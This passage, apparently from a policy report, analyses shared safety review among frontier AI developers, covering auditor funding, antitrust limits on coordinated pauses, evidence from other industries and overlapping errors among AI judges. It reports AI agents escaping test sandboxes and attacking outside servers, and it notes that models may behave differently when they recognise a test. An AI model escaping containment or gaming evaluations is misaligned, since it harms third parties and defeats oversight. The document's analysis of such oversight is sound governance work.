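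The auditors will start work before the companies have agreed on the minimum standards to check. The Standards Authority may not exist by then, so the companies could choose their auditors before it sets qualifications for them. An early start still has some value, because an auditor can first find out what each developer records and who reads it.

The auditors will also need to search the records systematically, because a random check would probably miss break-ins as rare as Anthropic's. They could search every run for connections to outside computers, but only if the developer had kept the records and allowed the search.

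### Who should pay the examiners

Nearly all these designs depend on funding from the companies they examine. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage investments paid agencies to rate them. An agency that gave a low rating could lose the bank's business to a more generous competitor. Many highly rated investments later failed.

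The comparison fits the White House accord better than it fits Hassabis's plan. Under the accord, each developer hires an auditor and could look for a more lenient one next time. With a single standards body, developers could not shop around, but they could still threaten to withdraw their money. FINRA tries to limit such influence by giving public representatives more board seats than industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public representatives' interests can change over time.

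They propose separating the funding by task instead. Only neutral funders would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Companies would sign multi-year agreements combining funding with access to their models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The agreements would cover undeployed internal systems. This would let evaluators see the kind of model involved in the Hugging Face attack, though they would also need access to the machines it ran on.

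### Secrets, allies and weak measurements

Independence and national security are two of the five questions that Nguyen and colleagues want settled before anyone creates the body. A body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings could help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing general ratings, giving detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classifying the most dangerous details. To work for incident sharing, this system would need a way to tell other developers about a shared fault without revealing how to exploit it.

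They also doubt that allied governments would accept an American body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards, and recommend reserving seats for those governments. Altman has instead suggested an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Axios, the forum would certify countries as well as companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to encourage compliance. The British government wants to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI (The National).

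The fourth question is how to get access to models and enough skilled examiners, since companies now control most of both. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to lend technical staff at the start, while the body creates stable careers for evaluators and sets conflict-of-interest rules.

Finally, Nguyen and colleagues ask whether anyone can measure a frontier model's safety well enough to certify it. Because tests go out of date and developers change their models after testing, they recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's scores on one day. This would suit the break-ins of 2026, since OpenAI's main failure was in how it contained its agents and responded to warnings. However, the chemical industry's certification programme also examined management systems, and researchers found no clear effect on accidents or emissions. Inspectors would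 need to test whether the monitoring stops an agent, for example by staging an escape attempt without telling the on-call staff.

### Meta's objection

Zuckerberg wants each company to be responsible for its own products. Huang regards AI safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve and says that regulation could slow innovation, according to ETV Bharat. If companies all relied on one body, its mistakes could affect them all, and a company's engineers know its systems better than outsiders do.

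But Meta's own models hacked outside systems in 2026, and the victims of such attacks are not customers a developer fears losing. Leaving safety to companies would protect these victims better if the law made developers pay for the damage and disclose it. Meta did sign the White House accord, which fits its position because the accord leaves each company in charge of its own controls.

### Whether large developers would benefit

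A common standard could also protect the largest companies from competition. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the American laboratories of forming a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs safeguards, but The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the dispute is "over who writes them" and whose interests they protect.

The cost of a review would weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If a review cost $5 million, it would take 0.05% of annual revenue at a company earning $10 billion and 5% at one earning $100 million. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process.

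Hassabis's plan addresses part of this objection. It exempts models below the frontier and gives developers of open models a place on the board. A small company would still face the full cost as soon as its model crossed the threshold, which is when it would begin to compete with the largest firms. The body could charge fees in proportion to revenue and provide the testing equipment itself. It would also need to keep its founders from setting the threshold alone, since they could choose one that would burden their nearest rivals.

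Amodei's request for a narrow exemption from competition law has added to the suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said companies seeking both new regulation and such an exemption could appear to be "moat digging", according to Fladgate.

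## Whether competition law allows developers to cooperate on safety

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rival companies may agree to do together. Under current American law, AI developers can probably share incident reports and run common tests. Amodei wants them to be able to agree to slow down together, but such an agreement would risk breaking the law even if safety were their only motive.

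### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, a court will normally hold the agreement illegal per se, meaning that it will not consider their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

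Suppose three developers agree never to charge less than $30 a month for a chatbot, so that each can afford more safety staff. A court would rule the agreement illegal without asking how they spent the money. If they built a safety test together instead, a court would ask whether the test led to better products and whether it kept smaller rivals out of the market.

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that companies can't easily defend an agreement by arguing that competition is too dangerous in their industry, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. The Supreme Court rejected such an argument from an American engineers' association, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

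Competition law is a particular problem for agreements to prevent AI agents from breaking into computer systems. A shared test may help developers sell better products, which counts as a benefit to competition. But an agreement to pause would mostly protect outsiders, such as the owners of servers that an agent might attack, and a court might not count that benefit.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. Authorities may not need to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that EU officials investigating pricing software consider it enough to show "concerted practices or information exchange". Developers who told one another their release plans and then all waited could face a similar case. The EU exempts some joint research.

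### From incident reports to a joint pause

The table lists five forms of cooperation, from least to most risky under American law. It draws on Felstead's 2025 paper on cooperation between frontier developers and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026.

| Cooperation | How a court would probably judge it | Why | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
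| Sharing incident reports | By its effects | A technical warning does not limit what anyone sells | Including prices, release dates or product plans |
| Common tests | By their effects | Tests can improve products, and each developer still decides what to release | Giving rivals access to unreleased models |
| Joint certification | By its effects | A certificate helps customers choose, but can shut out companies that lack one | Requirements that only the founders can afford |
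| Agreeing to delay a release | Perhaps illegal outright | Customers have fewer products to choose from for a time | A delay longer than any joint test needs |
| Agreeing to pause development | At serious risk of being illegal outright | It holds back future products as well as finished ones | No clear trigger or end date |

Antitrust law would probably not have stopped OpenAI from warning Anthropic in May 2026 that an agent had reached the internet through shared package software. The warning would not have needed to include the model's planned launch date. A shared body could remove such details before passing a report on, much as NASA removes pilots' names.

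In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were sharing ways to stop others from copying their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on that exchange but said his team monitored collaboration between AI companies.

Certification carries more risk because it can affect who is able to sell. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, questioned a panel of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One contributor warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could reduce this risk by letting any developer take its tests at a fair price.

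The legality of an agreement to delay a release depends in large part on whether it supports a real joint project. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* explains that American courts condemn "naked" agreements, which have no such purpose, but may weigh the effects of a restriction that a legitimate collaboration needs. Developers might therefore be able to defend a promise to hold back a model for 30 days while a joint team tests it, but probably not a promise that nobody will launch a model before March.

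Safety alerts could raise the same problem. A shared body can tell its members that an agent has escaped and recommend that they stop similar tests without breaking competition law, as long as each member decides for itself. If the members had agreed to follow such recommendations, the alert would look more like a joint pause, though a short halt to risky tests might not reduce any member's sales.

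### How the idea of a coordinated pause developed

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Each had reason to fear that its competitors would keep training.

Later that year, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a narrower scheme for GovAI. Developers would stop only when a test found a sufficiently dangerous ability:

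1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, investigates the failure and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

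Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a pause among AI developers. In the weakest, developers promise nothing and pause only under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk there, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements and each developer would be acting alone. In the strongest, the law requires the pause, which removes the antitrust problem because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

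The other two versions are harder to judge. Developers could sign a joint contract to pause, which Felstead thinks a court might well condemn as a limit on output. Or each could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test all their models and tell everyone to pause if one failed. Alaga and Schuett found this version especially promising and supposed that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they noted they were not antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. But independent, objective tests would give the developers a better argument for having a court weigh the effects.

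Developers could also abuse the scheme in the way antitrust law is meant to prevent. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, while one that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. They propose transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. They leave open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, and have no empirical evidence that the scheme would work.

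Interest in pausing grew in 2026. In June, the Anthropic Institute wrote in an essay that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist.

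OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by stopping its own tests, without a coordinated pause. The case for coordination is stronger when a danger affects every developer and any developer that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors.

### Why an effective pause is the hardest to defend

A reliable pause needs firm commitments, notices to other members, checks that everyone has stopped and penalties for those that have not. Felstead points out that these features would also help prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Developers could reduce the legal risk by each deciding for themselves whether to pause, but then none could be sure that the others would stop.

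OpenAI's charter shows how a unilateral promise can turn into an agreement. The company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start assisting it, if the rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the rival's consent to help. The arrangement could then become an agreement to limit output. However, the promise is so vague that it may never take effect.

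Courts sometimes make exceptions for unusual industries. Sports teams, for example, must agree on rules to play one another, so the Supreme Court has weighed the effects of some restrictions on college sports instead of condemning them outright. Felstead thinks a court might also be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders.

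A developer might not want to risk a lawsuit over safety cooperation, even if it expected to win. State attorneys general, customers and competitors can sue, and a successful private plaintiff can collect three times its losses. Felstead argues that fear of such lawsuits discourages even cooperation that courts would probably allow.

That argument is plausible for pauses but weaker for lighter forms of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share warnings, both without an antitrust exemption. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their mistakes secret, so changing antitrust law would not necessarily make them share more.

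### Protections that already exist

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before it starts a joint project. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to answer. A favourable answer describes only the department's present intentions and does not stop private lawsuits. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for civil antitrust cases, can also issue advisory opinions.

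The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers firmer protection for joint research and for organisations that set standards. It requires courts to weigh the effects of the activities it covers. Participants that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount.

The Act would probably cover developers that signed a contract to design safety tests together. It excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a participant's products, so it may not cover an agreement to pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow pauses that address a specific risk, have a time limit and are open to review. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight also considers the existing protection partial.

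Companies that share information about cyber threats have had the strongest protection from antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts them when they exchange signs of an attack or ways to defend against it. On a natural reading, the exemption could cover a report that an agent had exploited a flaw in shared software, but not a report that a chatbot flattered its users. Congress originally set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025, so a developer would need to check that an extension is in force before relying on the exemption.

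The Justice Department and the FTC also said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement does not depend on the 2015 Act, but it is guidance and does not grant immunity. Felstead favours a new exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one that would still let the authorities seek a court order against anticompetitive conduct.

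In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Those guidelines included "safety zones", such as one for companies that together held no more than 20% of a market, but these would probably not have helped the largest AI developers. By July 2026 the agencies were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

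### The argument over a waiver in autumn 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

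The same day, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety. He is probably right about ordinary safety discussions, but the three might still need one to agree to slow down, which is where Amodei's request matters most.

Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was also sceptical. He said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it, according to Mondaq. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, said on 17 September that the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern but said none had asked, as Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports.

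*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators by 7 October. They wanted an exemption broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond discussing safety.

Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Some recommended business review letters, which could address a particular plan without a new law. One objected to letting officials trade off competition against safety, arguing that officials lack the expertise and might then have to consider many other social goals.

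Neither agency appears to have issued antitrust guidance on AI safety cooperation by 4 December 2026. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, which *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes as advice on how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls. Under the memo, finding problems early and reporting them to the authorities can count in a company's favour. This gives developers some reason to report incidents, but the memo does not explain what they may agree with a competitor.

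## What separates shared review that reduced harm from shared review that did not

American competition law would probably let AI developers share incident reports and run common tests, but other industries have done both with very different results. The table below compares those industries' arrangements with the ones AI developers have or plan. In the table, evidence is "strong" if researchers assigned the review at random, "moderate" if they compared participants with similar non-participants, and "weak" if they had no sound comparison.

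| Arrangement | What members pool | Who can compel action | Protection for reports | How people measure outcomes | Evidence | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: INPO | Inspectors, incident reports, ratings | The NRC; the insurer, through premiums | Confidential to members | Shutdowns, outages, radiation dose | Weak | Probably safer |
| Aviation: confidential reports to NASA | Individuals' reports | The FAA, but not NASA | Names removed, some penalties waived | Reports and alerts | Weak | Hazards repaired; accidents prevented unknown |
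| Aviation: joint safety team | Accident studies, flight data | The FAA, for some fixes | Data stay with each airline | Fatality risk | Weak | Probably safer |
| Aviation: IATA's audit | Audit results | IATA, by expulsion | Airline must consent to release | Accidents per million flights | Weak | Members safer; cause unclear |
| Drug trials: monitoring committees | Experts' judgement of one trial | The sponsor; later the regulator | Hidden from the sponsor during the trial | Deaths and side effects in each group | Weak | Less harm when sponsors follow the advice |
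| Medicines on sale: pooled reports | Suspected side effects | National regulators | Less needed, as reporters seldom admit a mistake | Unusual shares of reports | Weak | Finds rare harms, can miss common ones |
| Chemicals: Responsible Care | Codes of practice | In practice, nobody | No incident reports | Emissions register, accident records | Moderate | Pollution no better; accidents perhaps fewer |
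| Chemicals: later certification | Outside audits | The trade association | No incident reports | The same | Moderate | No clear effect |
| Hospitals: New England heart surgeons | Results, training, visits | Nobody | No incident reports | Deaths, adjusted for risk | Weak | Fewer deaths, but also elsewhere |
| Hospitals: surgical results programme | Comparative results | Nobody | No incident reports | Deaths, complications | Moderate | No clear effect |
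| Hospitals: British lung units | One-day visits | Nobody | No incident reports | Services offered | Strong, but a small trial | No clear effect |
| AI: Frontier Model Forum | Warnings | Nobody | Confidential to members | No published figures | None | Unknown |
| AI: OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests | Tests of released models | Nobody | Results published | Test scores | Weak | Faults found; harm prevented unknown |
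| AI: SAFE (draft) | Incidents and near misses | Nobody | Confidential, without immunity | Undecided | None | Not yet operating |
| AI: Standards Authority (planned) | Standards, perhaps tests | No announced power | Undecided | Undecided | None | Not yet operating |

More careful comparisons tend to show smaller benefits. This may partly be because a good comparison requires many firms to stay outside a scheme, and a scheme that firms can safely ignore may also be weak. INPO has no comparison group because no utility could easily leave it. The weak evidence for INPO therefore does not imply that it achieved as little as Responsible Care.

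Simpson and colleagues draw four lessons for AI consortia from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to develop five recommendations for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators. They describe consortia as key to better safety in both industries. Successful cases can show how a good scheme works, but not which of its features mattered, because a failed scheme may have had the same ones. RAND used a wider range of cases, including the chemical and health care industries, though it was studying rules on security.

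### Features that go with success

Six features could explain the different results: failures that recur across firms, countable outcomes, shared blame, protected reporting, practical help and a regulator. If each is present or absent, there are 64 combinations, far more than the number of cases, so the cases can't isolate the effect of any one feature. They can still show that some features are not enough by themselves.

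A warning is most useful when the same failure can happen elsewhere, as it did with the stuck valves at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. But surgical complications also recur across hospitals, and the programme that showed hospitals how their results compared did not measurably reduce them. Review can also help when the danger is not shared, as drug monitoring committees can protect patients from a danger peculiar to one drug.

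Counting outcomes helps a shared safety body identify its weakest members and check whether its advice worked. But researchers found little benefit from shared review in hospitals, which count deaths, or in American factories, which had to report their emissions. Good records may simply have made it possible to see how little the reviews helped. NASA's reporting system has led to repairs, but nobody can count the accidents it prevented.

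Shared blame gives firms a reason to set up a shared safety body. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Morris, a nuclear official, as saying "the industry knows we sink or swim together". Chemical firms also shared blame after Bhopal, but they assessed their own progress, whereas INPO sent inspectors. Trout describes nuclear power as an unusually effective case of self-regulation in which INPO relies mostly on peer pressure. But in one of Trout's examples, INPO got two senior executives fired by leaking damning information to the NRC.

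Protected reporting seems to produce more reports, but someone still has to act on them. Near-miss records had shown the danger near Reagan National Airport before the 2025 collision. INPO's confidential exchanges did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse either.

Practical help matters most when a repair is difficult. According to Claims Journal, nuclear companies help one another when problems arise, and the New England surgeons trained together for years. Visitors also helped the British lung teams, but the teams did not control the money for new services. The committee in the heart-drug trial gave no practical help. It only had to recommend stopping the drugs, and the investigators needed no new skills to stop them.

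The same distinction applies to AI. A developer trying to make a chatbot less sycophantic without making it cold could use advice from people who have done so, but if its agents have reached the internet without permission during a test, it needs someone who can stop the test.

A regulator can supply that authority, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. But regulators also approved the TGN1412 trial, left Vioxx on sale and let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. The New England surgeons had no regulator behind their programme, but their results are a weak exception because deaths also fell in Massachusetts, which was not part of it.

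The evidence best supports combining a reviewer who can recognise a specific danger with someone who has the power and is willing to act on the warning. INPO and the NRC eventually provided both at Peach Bottom, as the monitoring committee and investigators did in the heart-drug trial. This conclusion rests on a few well-documented cases, not a statistical comparison.

### How many repeats an alert could prevent

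A simple formula estimates the share of all mishaps that alerts would prevent:

*share prevented = c × (K − 1)/K × t × a*

Here *c* is the share of mishaps that come from faults common to all the firms, and *K* is the number of firms. *t* is the share of repeats at other firms that would happen after the alert, and *a* is the share of those later repeats that firms prevent by acting on it. The formula assumes that each common fault would otherwise cause one mishap at every firm.

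Suppose five firms would have 100 mishaps between them, and half come from faults the firms share. Of those 50, ten are first occurrences, which no alert can prevent, and 40 are repeats. If 60% of the repeats would happen after an alert goes out, alerts could prevent 24 of them. If firms act on the alerts in 70% of those cases, they prevent about 17 of the 100 mishaps.

These inputs are invented, but they show how much the benefit of alerts depends on speed. If only 20% of repeats were still to come when alerts arrived, the alerts would prevent fewer than 6% of mishaps. Even instant alerts that every firm obeyed would prevent only 40%, because the rest are first occurrences or come from faults specific to one firm.

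The share of common faults also depends on how broadly the alert describes them. A warning about Irregular's open connection would have applied to fewer firms than a warning about agents finding ways onto the internet. But a broad warning is harder to act on, so broadening an alert to raise *c* could also lower *a*.

The formula also leaves out repeats within one firm, such as those at OpenAI in 2026.

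### Why ten reviewers may see little more than three

A joint body could also have several reviewers examine the same model or test environment. If, for example, each caught 30% of the faults independently of the others, *n* reviewers would together catch *1 − 0.7ⁿ* of them.

Suppose all the reviewers miss the same 40% of faults, perhaps because they use the same test, and each independently catches half of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 30% of all faults, but *n* reviewers together catch only *0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)* of them.

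| Reviewers | Share caught if independent | Share caught with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

With the shared blind spot, adding seven reviewers to the first three raises the share of faults caught by about seven percentage points. Adding one reviewer who used a different method and caught only a fifth of the faults the others cannot see would raise it by eight. A body could not detect the blind spot by checking how many faults each reviewer finds, because each reviewer's success rate is the same whether or not the blind spot is shared.

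Software engineers met this problem decades ago. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, students at two universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. In a million tests, 23 of the versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have by chance, and in some tests eight failed together. The programmers had also found the same parts of the task difficult.

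Human reviewers can find very different problems in the same material. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four people look for problems in the same four videotaped trials of a product. Of the 93 problems they found, 46% were noticed by only one evaluator and 20% by all four. *The evaluator effect*, a review of 11 such studies, reports average agreement between two evaluators ranging from 5% to 65%.

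These results suggest that a second or third human reviewer is often worth the cost. However, the 93 problems are only those that somebody noticed, so the study cannot show how many all four missed.

### How far AI evaluators' mistakes overlap

Developers increasingly use AI models to evaluate other models, as Anthropic did when a copy of Claude scored replies in its 2025 tests with OpenAI. Evaluators from different companies may not provide independent opinions, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The wrong answers of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

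*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A developer could therefore get a flattering result from a rival's model without either company intending it.

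Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. If *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors, a panel of *k* judges is worth

*k / [1 + (k − 1)r]*

independent judges. In the main test, *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise the panel's worth above about 2.6.

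Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

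Adding different kinds of judges helped somewhat, but a more varied panel is not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from the equivalent of about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose only from 90% to 91.5%, while the three models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own.

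The models in these experiments answered questions or graded text, so the figures do not measure how often two AI auditors would miss the same flaw in a sandbox. The consistent overlap is still a good reason not to count agreement among several companies' models as several independent approvals.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that even very different reviewers will all miss a harm if they keep to the same predefined test and the test leaves it out. In a current open model, prompts in other languages revealed harms that English tests missed. Gaikwad recommends using evaluators who work in different settings from the developers.

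A shared body could require a small set of common tests and leave part of each review to people who choose their own methods. It could also plant known faults in a test environment and record which reviewers find each one. Faults that everyone misses would reveal a blind spot the reviewers share, at least for the kinds of fault the body thought to plant.

### Where AI differs from the other industries

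Because AI models change quickly, a larger share of AI mishaps may be the first of their kind, which would lower *c* in the formula for alerts. If only a fifth of mishaps came from common faults, the same five firms would prevent about 7% instead of 17%.

There are also few frontier developers. With three firms instead of five, and the other inputs at their original values, the alerts would prevent 14% of mishaps. More importantly, three companies have few outside experts to choose from, and those experts may have learned the same methods. A shared body could recruit some reviewers from universities, security companies and the industries that use AI.

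AI developers' secrecy can weaken reviews as well as alerts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources, and that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. An aircraft part cannot do this, although hospital staff apparently took more care during surprise inspections. If a model behaved well in every test it recognised, adding more reviewers who relied on such tests would not reveal problems in its behaviour elsewhere. To find those, reviewers would need to examine records of the model's ordinary work.

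Finally, nobody has a settled measure of a model's safety. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) points out that the tests behind developers' safety policies often check for dangerous abilities instead of verifying that a model is safe or reliable. For example, a model that is unable to help build a weapon can still break into a stranger's server.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that experts lack agreed methods for evaluating the risk of losing control of AI models, or even the models' ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons. The proposed framework for governing frontier AI that it was commenting on would leave the US government's testing centre to develop these methods later, with the companies it evaluates. Until then, an auditor can check whether a developer has sensible procedures, but has no agreed way to check whether its models are safe.
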